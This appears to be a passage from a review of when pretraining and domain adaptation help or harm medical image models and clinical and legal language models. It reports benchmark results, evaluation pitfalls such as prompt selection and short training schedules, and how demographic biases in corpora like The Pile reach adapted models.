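The largest gains from pretraining are on retinal images, the same kind of data on which Raghu and colleagues had found almost none. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, tested 12 or 13 models on each of four tasks. Some were pretrained on general image collections such as ImageNet, while RETFound, which has 303 million weights, was pretrained on retinal images. The gain is the average accuracy of the pretrained models minus that of the models trained from scratch, in percentage points.

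| Task | Images | Gain from pretraining | Best general model | Best RETFound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling eight categories apart on cross-sectional (OCT) scans | 24,000 | 5.18 | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Detecting glaucoma | 114,381 | 9.13 | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Grading diabetic macular oedema | 2,264 | 10.70 | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 18.41 | 69.61% | 71.15% |

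Every pretrained model beat every scratch model on every task. The gains were much larger than those in *Transfusion*, even with more than 140,000 images, probably in part because three of the four scratch models were transformers. The training may also have disadvantaged the scratch models, which had 100 passes through the data and none of the random flips or colour changes that Raghu and colleagues used to discourage memorising.

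The averages also compare eight or nine pretrained models with only four trained from scratch, with one run per model, and Isztl and colleagues report each model's best validation score. The gain from pretraining varies a good deal between matched pairs. On macular oedema, it was 20.25 points for one transformer and 4.16 for a convolutional network. The results convincingly show the direction of the effect but not its size on the larger datasets.

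Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) provide evidence with stronger controls in *nnFoundation*. They pretrained a convolutional network and a transformer on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes by hiding parts of each scan and training the networks to fill them in. Before pretraining, they removed volumes that duplicated scans in the test collections. With ten labelled training scans, the pretrained convolutional network scored about 3 Dice points higher than the same network trained from scratch. This is an average over six datasets, with three random samples of training cases for each.

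With full training sets, the advantage was smaller. Across 34 segmentation datasets, the pretrained network beat nnU-Net by 1.9 points. nnU-Net is a widely used program that designs a network to suit each dataset, for instance by adjusting for the spacing between slices, and trains it from scratch. None of the competing pretrained models beat nnU-Net.

The results for outlining the pancreas and its tumours show how much the choice of scratch control matters:

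| Dice score | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network design | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Design fitted to the dataset | 63.7 | 67.0 |

Pretraining adds 5.3 points to the fixed design and 3.3 points to the fitted one. The pretrained fixed network still scores 1.9 points below the fitted network trained from scratch, but, as with CBraMod and ATCNet, the design explains this gap, not the pretraining.

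Pretraining also helped on data from other sites and scanners, where the pretrained convolutional network scored 74.9 and the same network trained from scratch scored 70.4. However, Harsy and colleagues trained for only 150 epochs in that test, instead of their usual 1,000, so the network trained from scratch may not have finished learning.

The same doubt applies to the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, who also trained segmentation models for 150 epochs. The short schedule may partly explain why the ResEncL trained from scratch ranked low on kidneys and arteries, but it can't explain the model's high ranks on brain age and time since stroke, because it would have hurt its results there too.

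Even nnFoundation showed negative transfer in classification, where pretraining improved the transformer by 8.3 AUC points but left the convolutional network worse than the same network trained from scratch. Harsy and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between filling in hidden parts of a scan and judging the whole image, similar to the one Huang and colleagues studied in prostate MRI. The explanation fits the brain age results, but neither Harsy and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested it directly. Harsy and colleagues also didn't audit performance by patient group.

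### Medical or natural images?

Pretraining on everyday photographs can help a medical image model more than pretraining on medical images. In 2022 Mei and colleagues released RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images similar in size to ImageNet, and reported that networks pretrained on it did better on radiology tasks. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, repeated part of that study and added four datasets. ImageNet pretraining gave the highest AUC on six of the seven datasets. On breast ultrasound the best ImageNet result was 95.1%, compared with 91.0% for RadImageNet and 85.2% for training from scratch. RadImageNet did better only on knee MRI, by 97.3% to 97.1%.

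On thyroid ultrasound, both results with RadImageNet pretraining (62.7% and 63.7%) were below the 64.3% reached by training from scratch. These differences are not evidence that pretraining did harm, given 480 images and standard deviations of 5 to 9 points.

Juodelyte and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Mei and colleagues to training settings, and they don't conclude that ImageNet is the better source. They used a learning rate ten times lower than Mei and colleagues did and trained for up to 200 epochs instead of 30. They also advise higher learning rates for RadImageNet than for ImageNet, so their fixed rate may have put RadImageNet at a disadvantage.

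Networks with similar AUCs can also rely on different features of the images. In *Source Matters* (2024), Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues planted a small tag on training scans that showed a lung mass, then tested the networks on scans where the tag appeared only on healthy patients. On CT, the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02, so it ranked almost every pair of patients the wrong way round. The RadImageNet network's AUC fell to 0.22. When the planted clue was an invisible smoothing of the image, the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01, and the RadImageNet network's only from 0.83 to 0.60.

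Networks trained from scratch were no safer than those pretrained on ImageNet. On CT their performance dropped about as much, and on X-rays they seemed unaffected only because they tended to classify every patient as healthy. RadImageNet may therefore be worth choosing even where it doesn't improve accuracy, at least for CT. On X-rays, which RadImageNet doesn't contain, it gave no protection against a deliberately added noise pattern.

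Pretraining data may have to match the target data much more closely than just being medical. *From pre-training to downstream performance* fine-tuned a small transformer on 75,312 chest X-rays after various kinds of pretraining, with five seeds. Scores are mean AUCs and are comparable only within a column.

| Pretraining | Same X-ray collection | Hospital data from Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6481 | 0.5906 |
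| ImageNet | 0.7780 | 0.8071 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.7970 | 0.9046 |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays | 0.8036 | 0.9143 |
| ImageNet, then retinal scans | 0.7729 | 0.7733 |
| ImageNet, then chest CT | 0.7605 | 0.7703 |

Only pretraining on chest X-rays gave better results than ImageNet pretraining. An extra stage on chest CT made the model worse, even though the scans show the same part of the body. That model still did far better than the one trained from scratch, so pretraining as a whole did no harm. However, fine-tuning lasted only 30 epochs, which again favours pretrained weights. The X-rays in the table's pretraining rows are not from the same collection as the test images. Pretraining on the test collection scored higher still, up to 0.8106, but the 100,000 images sampled for it must have included at least 13,000 of the test images, without their labels.

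An extra medical training stage also harmed image generation. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) trained models to produce synthetic scans. They measured the distance between generated and real images with gFID, where lower is better. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones lowered gFID by 21% to 34% in models that generate pixels directly, and by 14% in one that works on a compressed version of the image.

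When models generated four kinds of brain MRI image together, starting directly from ImageNet weights gave a score of 40.17, where lower is better. Adding an intermediate training stage on single brain images worsened the score to 50.90, and adding one on RadImageNet worsened it to 75.40. The RadImageNet stage made little difference when the models generated one kind of image at a time. Copying only the scale of the pretrained weights, which had helped ResNet-50 in *Transfusion*, gave a worse score than ordinary random initialization (62.64 against 41.27). These results about image generation may not carry over to diagnosis, but they are another reason to test an added medical stage before keeping it.

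### When a scratch run is worth its cost

Training a single network takes a modest amount of time. Tang and colleagues recorded 1,820 hours in total, or about 11 hours per candidate per segmentation task. With 1,000 epochs instead of 150, the same run would take about 75 hours, and a proper search over settings would multiply that.

The run is most worthwhile when the model must give one answer for a whole 3D scan, such as an age or a time. Networks trained from scratch finished in the top three on three of the five such tasks, and frozen features gave no reliable way to identify the best model. The run is also worthwhile when a convolutional network was pretrained by filling in missing parts of images and the new task is classification, because that combination failed in nnFoundation.

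A large labelled dataset is another good reason to compare the pretrained model with one trained from scratch. With 50,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50's gain from pretraining had shrunk to 0.4 points, and a loss for one disease or patient group could easily outweigh that. For segmentation, the team should run nnU-Net whenever the pretrained model has a fixed design, because fitting the design to the dataset may help more than pretraining.

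A model trained from scratch is unlikely to outperform a pretrained one when a team has only ten labelled scans, or is training a transformer on a few thousand images. The team would learn more by using the computing time to test a second pretrained model, preferably one pretrained on a different kind of data.

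## When pretraining and domain training help or harm clinical and legal text models

Hospitals and courts can't train a large language model from random weights, so they can't measure its negative transfer gap directly and have to use other controls.

One control is the general model from which a medical or legal model was built. Comparing the two shows whether the extra training helped. That training is often domain pretraining, in which developers continue training the model on unlabelled papers, clinical notes or judgments. If the adapted model does worse than the general one, this is still negative transfer, but the harm comes from the medical or legal text rather than the web text.

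The other control is a smaller model trained only on domain text. Comparing it with a model first trained on general text shows whether the general text helped, provided the two have the same architecture and amount of training. Comparing it with a much larger prompted model shows which system to use, but not why, because the two differ in size, data and form of adaptation.

### Training on medical text alone

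Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, tested whether pretraining on general text helps a medical model. They used BERT, a network with about 100 million weights that labels text but doesn't write it. Their version, PubMedBERT, started from random weights and trained only on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They then fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets for tasks such as finding drug names and answering yes/no questions.

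| Pretraining text | Vocabulary | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| General, then PubMed (BioBERT) | General | 80.34 |
| General, then PubMed | PubMed | 80.03 |
| PubMed only, half the training | PubMed | 80.23 |
| PubMed only (PubMedBERT) | PubMed | 81.16 |

The original BERT, pretrained without medical text, scored 76.11, so medical pretraining clearly helped. The models in the second and fourth rows used the same vocabulary and total computation, and the one that started from general text scored 1.13 points lower. Almost all of that difference comes from two datasets with very small test sets (140 questions and 20 sentence pairs). On the other 11, gains and losses cancel out. The result is good evidence that general text added nothing, but only weak evidence of negative transfer.

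Gu and colleagues attribute much of PubMedBERT's advantage to its vocabulary. BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and its general vocabulary splits "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven. Yet giving the PubMed vocabulary to a model first trained on general text didn't raise its score. The comparison with BioBERT is imperfect, because BioBERT came from another group and its training differed in other ways, but the result suggests that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation.

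Pretraining PubMedBERT took about five days on 16 graphics processors, which a large hospital group could afford. It also needed 3 billion words, and many specialities and languages don't have that much medical text. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in French, continuing to pretrain a general model on medical text gave results competitive with those of a medical model trained from scratch, at a fraction of the cost.

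### Legal pretraining and the difficulty of the task

Early legal pretraining had produced gains of only 0 to about 3 points. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that the test tasks were too easy or too unlike the pretraining text. They built a harder task, CaseHOLD, from 53,137 passages in US judgments. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements gives that case's holding (the legal rule it established).

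Zheng and colleagues also added a control that earlier studies had often lacked. A legal model made by continuing BERT's training might outperform BERT simply because it has trained for longer. They therefore gave one copy of BERT a million extra steps on Wikipedia and another a million extra steps on 3.4 million US court decisions. They also trained a third model from random weights on the decisions, with a legal vocabulary, for the same total of two million steps. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

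| Task | Simple network | BERT | BERT, extra general text | BERT, extra legal text | Legal text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting sentences that overrule a case | 0.910 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Spotting unfair terms of service | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| CaseHOLD | 0.399 | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.695 |

Extra training on legal text seems to improve BERT's score on terms of service by 2.8 points. The resulting model scores 2.3 points lower than a copy of BERT given extra training on general text, though the margins of error overlap. Without that second comparison, a reader would have attributed the gain to the legal text, when it came from longer training.

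Zheng and colleagues measured how legal each task was by comparing the errors of BERT and the legal model before fine-tuning. CaseHOLD was the only task on which the legal model had the lower error, and it also had the largest gain after fine-tuning. Overruling sentences are legal too, but judges word them so explicitly that even the simple network scored 0.910, which left little room for improvement.

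The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three tasks. CaseHOLD also favours the legal models because it comes from the same collection of judgments as their pretraining data. Zheng and colleagues held out the decisions used for the questions from pretraining, but other decisions in the pretraining data may cite the same cases for the same rule.

As with medical images, pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With a single training question, the legal model led the general one by 17.6 points on CaseHOLD, and with the full training set it led by about 6.

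### Medical models against their own bases

The PubMedBERT and CaseHOLD studies tested small models whose general versions were trained on little specialist text. Large models are trained on much more of the web, probably including many of the same papers and judgments. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models of 7 to 70 billion weights with the exact models their developers had started from.

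For each model and dataset, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples, and kept the one that did best on validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The percentages below are shares of all model-dataset pairs.

| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
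|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples in prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

With prompting alone, medical training hurt performance more often than it helped. After fine-tuning on each task, the medical models did better on knowledge questions, but only by 1.6 points on average. On clinical notes, which are closer to hospital work, models with and without medical training nearly always performed about equally.

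Some of the losses come from the format of the answer. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to output only an answer letter, the loss rate on knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. Clinical-Camel beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, on 87.5% of the clinical-note datasets with no examples in the prompt, but Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, and Clinical-Camel's training data included conversations. Its wins may therefore come more from learning how to answer questions than from learning medicine.

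### How an apparent gain arises

Most developers of these medical models reported improvements. Jeong and colleagues reproduced such improvements when they chose a prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted any accuracy advantage, however small, as a win. This raised the medical models' win rate on knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt, from 9.0% to 74.2%.

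The prompt matters because trivial details can affect a model's performance. On one set of questions, the best formats for Clinical-Camel and its base model differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". With three examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel won against its base on none of the knowledge datasets and lost on 36.4%. When both models used the prompts that worked best for Clinical-Camel, it won on 54.5% and lost on none.

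To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose two models are equally good and each one's accuracy varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 110 prompts will then score about 5 points above the average prompt. If a researcher tests both models with the prompt that works best for one, and that prompt is only average for the other, the first will seem about 5 points better.

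Sampling error also makes equally accurate models score differently. If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run and their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores on a 500-question test has a standard error of 2.9 points. Jeong and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Med, which reads images as well as text, on eight datasets, five of which had only 25 test questions. It beat its base model on five of the eight by raw accuracy, but on only one by the statistical test.

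### Newer medical models

More recent medical models have done better against their general bases. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by weighted average win rate. On the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 4B scored 0.378 and its general base, Gemma 3 4B, scored 0.321. The 27-billion-parameter versions scored 0.502 and 0.461. The largest medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored slightly below its base on these benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603) but above it on open-ended questions (0.568 against 0.516).

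Warner and colleagues didn't tune prompts for each model, so prompt choice may have affected the results for individual pairs. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because they took most prompts from the original benchmarks and didn't choose them to suit the medical models. They also wrote a lenient grader after noticing that medical models more often gave correct answers in the wrong format. With a strict grader, some of the gains might have disappeared.

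Medical models may also score higher on exams because their developers often include exam questions in the training data, as the makers of Med42 did. Those gains may not carry over to a hospital ward. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in daily practice.

The benefit also seems to shrink in larger models. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared the same MedGemma and Gemma models across eight specialities. The 4B medical model was better in most of them, by as much as 0.241 in nephrology, but the 27B medical model had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *MMBU* (2026) tested models that read medical images and found gains in several fields for some medical models, but Lingshu-32B,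 one of the larger ones, scored below its general counterpart in most fields.

A newer base model can matter more than medical training. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the medical models MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than their base models. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score. A hospital that spends a year adapting one model may find that the next general release does better.

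### Legal models and training on the task itself

People often use "specialisation" to mean either training a model on legal text in general or fine-tuning it on the exact task it will do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Lawma*, tested both approaches on 260 tasks from databases of US Supreme Court and appeals court decisions, such as identifying the issue in a case or whether the court overruled a precedent. A baseline that always gave the most common answer scored 40%.

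General legal training helped only a little. SaulLM 54B, a general model trained further on legal text, scored 47%, compared with 43% for its base model. Fine-tuning on the tasks helped much more, raising Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, from 59% to 87%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model in the test, scored 78% when prompted, and even a fine-tuned model with 135 million weights reached 77%. On seven of the ten tasks studied closely, a few hundred labelled examples were enough for fine-tuning to match or beat Claude.

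The commercial models date from early 2025 and had no prompt tuning, so the size of that lead is probably out of date. The effect of fine-tuning on Llama doesn't depend on those models.

The test also included LegalBERT, a small model pretrained on legal documents, which scored 24%. This score is poor evidence against small legal models, because LegalBERT was not fine-tuned on the tasks and can process only 512 tokens at a time, fewer than most of the opinions contain. It did far better on short inputs in *LAMUS* (2026), which fine-tuned models to classify single sentences from US judgments by their role in the argument. LegalBERT scored 81.3%, while Llama 3 8B scored 80.4% at first and 85.3% after a search over training settings. Because the search reversed the ranking, a fair comparison would need an equally thorough search for LegalBERT.

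Older legal models can also score poorly because of the base models they were built on. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compares models on a set of Chinese labour-law tasks. A model built for those tasks averaged 0.68, the best general model 0.61 and the best earlier legal model 0.29. Several of the earlier legal models started from versions of the first Llama, so their low scores don't show that legal training harmed them.

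### What adaptation can damage

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other work, so it can lose skills that the new data don't exercise. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights was fine-tuned on one narrow diagnostic task. Its score rose from 68.5% to 74.0% on English medical exam questions but fell from 89.7% to 87.1% on Chinese ones. The Chinese test had 3,426 questions, so the drop is too large to be explained by which questions were chosen. A smaller model's scores hardly changed after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. The two models differ in size as well as training method, so this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is safer.

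A model can also gain a skill and then partly lose it within one training run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on appeals court tasks and tracked its accuracy on Supreme Court tasks. Accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks rose by 18.8 points in the first fifth of training, then fell to 11.3 points above its starting level. Accuracy on the appeals court tasks kept improving, so tracking those tasks alone would not have revealed the decline.

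Adaptation can also make a model worse at following formatting instructions. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on 2,000 chest X-rays with written reasoning. When they asked the original model for a free narrative followed by a list of findings, their software couldn't read 0.2% of its answers. After fine-tuning on that format, the software couldn't read 21%. A version fine-tuned to give only the list had no such failures, so the long answers probably caused the problem.

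The same experiment shows how much the verdict on accuracy can depend on the test data. Berger and colleagues took another version, trained on shorter reasoning, and scored it by macro-F1, which gives rare and common findings equal weight:

| Model | Stanford X-rays | NIH X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.346 | 0.243 |

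Fine-tuning worsened performance on one hospital's images and improved it on the other's, and reinforcement learning reversed both effects. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the rewards the labelling habits shared by the training data and the Stanford set. Each test had only about 500 images, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Fine-tuning can worsen a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, even when accuracy doesn't fall. Further training on a small set of cases tends to raise the probability of answers the model already gets right. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases both before and after fine-tuning, but its confidence in every answer rises from 80% to 97%. If a doctor checks every case below 90% confidence, the doctor sees all 100 cases before fine-tuning and none afterwards, so the 20 errors go unreviewed.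 A team can check for this by grouping test cases by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

### Choosing between prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining

A team should start by prompting a current general model, because this needs the fewest labels and changes no weights. It should also try any released medical or legal model it could use, tune the prompt separately for each model, and keep several hundred labelled cases for a final test. If the general model is accurate enough on those cases and on cases from other sites, further training isn't worth the risk.

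If prompting falls short and the task is fixed, such as coding diagnoses or sorting judgments, the next step is to fine-tune an open-weight general model on a few hundred labelled examples. For short texts, PubMedBERT or a legal equivalent is a second candidate that needs little compute. After fine-tuning, the team should rerun the original model's tests, including tasks and languages missing from the new data, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. It should also check whether the model repeats patient records, since *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models memorised training data in every form of adaptation it examined.

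Continued pretraining is harder to justify for a large model. It makes most sense when labels are scarce, the team has plenty of unlabelled text, and the general model predicts that text poorly. The adapted model should be compared with the same base model given an equal amount of extra training on general text, with both then fine-tuned the same way. If the final system will be fine-tuned anyway, Jeong and colleagues' results suggest a gain of a point or two at best.

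Training a small model from scratch suits an organisation that has billions of words of text from its field, a labelling task, and a vocabulary that general models split into fragments. It also gives the organisation control over all of the model's training data. When there is less text, as in the French case, continuing to train a small general model costs less. A team with the budget for both approaches should fine-tune both models before choosing one.

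## How a bias passes from web data into an adapted model

A bias in web data reaches a hospital's or law firm's model in two stages. Pretraining stores patterns from the data in the base model's weights, and adaptation then keeps or changes what those weights do. Researchers study the first stage by counting what a large collection of text contains and comparing the counts with the output of models trained on it. They study the second by building base models with a known bias and checking how much of it remains after adaptation.

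### Disease mentions in The Pile

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, used Pythia and Mamba, two families of language models trained only on The Pile. The Pile is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. They counted how often each of 89 diseases appeared in it within 250 tokens of a word for one of six racial or ethnic groups or three gender groups. The group mentioned most often near each disease was the same when they used windows of 50 and 100 tokens.

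To measure a model's preferences, Chen and colleagues filled in ten sentence templates, such as "{disease} patients are usually {group}", with every disease and group. The model gives each sentence a score that reflects its probability, and they ranked the groups for each disease by average score over the ten templates. They then compared this ranking with those based on counts in The Pile and on real US prevalence. National health surveys gave consistent prevalence figures for only 15 of the 89 diseases. The table shows one of these 15, diabetes, with the ranking from Llama 3 70B, a larger model whose training data are not public.

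| Diabetes | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions near the disease in The Pile | 129,358 | 73,293 | 24,370 | 28,723 | 13,062 |
| US cases per 10,000 people | 860 | 1,310 | 1,320 | 1,140 | 2,350 |
| Rank in Llama 3 70B | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 1st | 4th |

Words for white people were the most frequent near 87 of the 89 diseases. Among the 15 diseases with data on real rates, Indigenous Americans had the highest rate for ten. The two rankings aren't quite comparable, because even a perfectly accurate corpus might mention diabetes most often near words for white people, the largest group in the United States. The counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells", which the researchers had no practical way to filter out of so much text.

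Pythia and Mamba models of every size ranked demographic groups for each disease in an order that had almost no correlation with real prevalence (Kendall's tau near zero). Their rankings usually agreed better with the counts in The Pile, especially for gender, as one would expect if the models had learned their preferences from the corpus, but the match was still loose. For race, the top group in the models was seldom the top group in The Pile. The models ranked Hispanic patients second from last for almost every disease, while Indigenous patients held that position in The Pile for 86 of the 89 diseases. For gender, larger models matched the corpus less closely than small ones. The match was no better for diseases that The Pile mentions often.

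Some of these rankings probably have little to do with disease. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian patients first for all 89 diseases when the templates were in English, and Black patients first for all 89 when they were in French. Knowledge about diabetes wouldn't change with the language of the template. More likely, the scores partly reflect how predictable each group's name is in that kind of sentence, whatever the disease.

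In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) did a similar count for 18 diseases in RedPajama, a corpus built to resemble the first Llama's training data. Only 8% of disease mentions had a racial term in the surrounding 100 words. Words for Black people made up 46% of those terms, although Black people are 12% of the US population. In The Pile, by contrast, words for white people were the most common for nearly every disease. RedPajama's pattern may partly come from "black" being used as a colour, or from writers who mention race mainly when a patient isn't white.

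Hansen and colleagues then compared their counts with patient cases written by GPT-4. For hypertension, Black patients were slightly over-represented in the corpus and far more over-represented in GPT-4's cases. For tuberculosis, Hispanic patients were under-represented in the corpus but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so the model may have learned from different text. It could also have linked race to illness indirectly, for example through poverty, which simple counts would miss. In either case, word counts alone are not a reliable way to predict a model's bias.

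### The small effect of alignment training

Developers usually give a base model alignment training before release, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this training by comparing each model's ranking of racial groups with its base model's ranking, again using Kendall's tau. The table shows Llama 2 70B and four models built from it, tested in English.

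| Model | Diseases with Black patients ranked first | Diseases with white patients ranked first | Agreement with base model | Agreement with real prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 70 | 19 | – | −0.17 |
| Trained on human feedback | 86 | 3 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Trained on example conversations | 65 | 24 | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Trained on preferred answers as well | 54 | 34 | 0.98 | −0.14 |
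| Trained further on medical text | 60 | 29 | 0.95 | −0.14 |

No version, including the one with extra medical training, came meaningfully closer to real prevalence. The rankings also stayed close to those of the base model, but the correlation can be high even when the top-ranked group changes for many diseases. When other developers trained Mistral 7B on example conversations, the number of diseases with white patients ranked first rose from 38 to 87, yet agreement with the base model was still 0.92. Swapping the top two of six groups reverses only one of the 15 pairs, which gives a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. If the model does this for about half the diseases and leaves the rest unchanged, the average tau is about 0.93.

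Alignment training had more effect on gender. Training on human feedback raised Llama 2 70B's agreement with real prevalence from −0.60 to 0.33. With only two groups, the model orders them either correctly or incorrectly for each disease, so these scores correspond to 3 and 10 correct out of 15 diseases. Guessing would get 10 or more right about 15% of the time, so even the better score is weak evidence of medical knowledge.

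### Nine small models and three corpora

Counting studies compare models that differ in many ways at once. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) instead trained their own models. They assembled HC4, a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, mostly from research papers and abstracts, and cut two general corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, to the same size. They then trained small versions of three architectures (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) on each corpus, for a total of nine models.

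Their test concerned pain relief. They took exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentions the pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". For the ethnicity test, they wrote versions of 72 cases that named one of seven ethnic groups, and a control version that named none. For each of nine opioids, they checked whether naming the group made the drug more or less probable as the next words. The result is a net score:

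**net score = number of opioids significantly more probable than in the control − number significantly less probable**

A score of +9 means naming the group raised the probability of every opioid, and −9 means it lowered every one of those probabilities. These are the scores for two of the groups, calculated from the counts that Maslenkova and colleagues report.

| Architecture | Group named | Medical corpus (HC4) | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
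|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | American Indian or Alaska Native | −3 | −1 | −9 |
| Llama 3 | American Indian or Alaska Native | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| Mistral | American Indian or Alaska Native | +6 | −5 | −3 |
| GPT-2 | White | +4 | −7 | −7 |
| Llama 3 | White | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Mistral | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Training on medical text often changed the direction of the bias without removing it. For white patients, all three models trained on HC4, the medical corpus, had positive scores, and all three trained on SlimPajama had negative ones. For patients described as elderly, the HC4 models had scores of −2, −4 and −2, compared with +3, 0 and +5 for the SlimPajama models.

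The corpus wasn't the only influence. On every corpus, the Llama 3 models had positive scores for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and the GPT-2 models had negative scores. Architecture may explain this, but with only one model for each combination of architecture and corpus, it could also be chance variation between training runs.

The net score counts drugs and ignores how much each probability changed. The Llama 3 model trained on HC4 scored between +3 and +9 for all seven groups, so naming any ethnicity made opioids more probable in that model. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the scores. The test also has no correct prescription to compare with. Caution about opioids in elderly patients can be good medicine, and so can treating pain that doctors have tended to overlook.

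A general bias test would have made the medical models look safer than they were. When Maslenkova and colleagues had the models continue Wikipedia sentences about actors, the HC4 models showed no significant shift in tone for men or women. But in the pain test, naming a patient's gender changed the probabilities they assigned to drugs.

The study's largest limitation is the size of its models, which have 124 to 179 million parameters, while a hospital's language model would usually have billions. The researchers suspect that larger models are less sensitive to ethnicity, gender and age, but they didn't have the computing power to test this.

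### Disputed claims and missing abbreviations

Web corpora also contain false medical claims. These show more clearly how training text becomes model output, because a claim is easier to recognise than an association. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three public corpora for 12 disputed claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. For each claim, they sampled documents in which the claim's two key terms appeared close together and used GPT-4o to classify each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The share in the table excludes documents that did neither. The figures are for Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens.

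| Claim | Share of documents in support | Estimated number in support |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoridated water increases cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

Jia and colleagues put each claim to four general models, first as a direct question ("Is there any evidence that...") and then as a leading one worded as if the claim were true. The models endorsed 10% of the claims when the question was direct and 31% when it was leading. Models with extra medical training did no better overall, endorsing 17% and 27%.

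The share of documents on a topic that supported a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number of supporting documents did. The magnet and microchip claims have about the same number of supporting documents in Dolma, but most documents on magnets endorse the claim and almost none on microchips do. All four models rejected the microchip claim when asked directly, but none of the three with public training data rejected the claims about magnets or fluoride. This suggests that a false claim can persist in a model if few pages refute it, though the result is early, since 12 claims and four models produced only 48 answers for each kind of question. Most of the supporting pages came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

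A corpus can also bias a model by leaving things out. The abbreviation "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to explain it. On a larger set of abbreviations, a model's accuracy correlated with the number of relevant documents in its corpus (0.56 to 0.72). This is much stronger evidence for the first stage than the disease rankings are.

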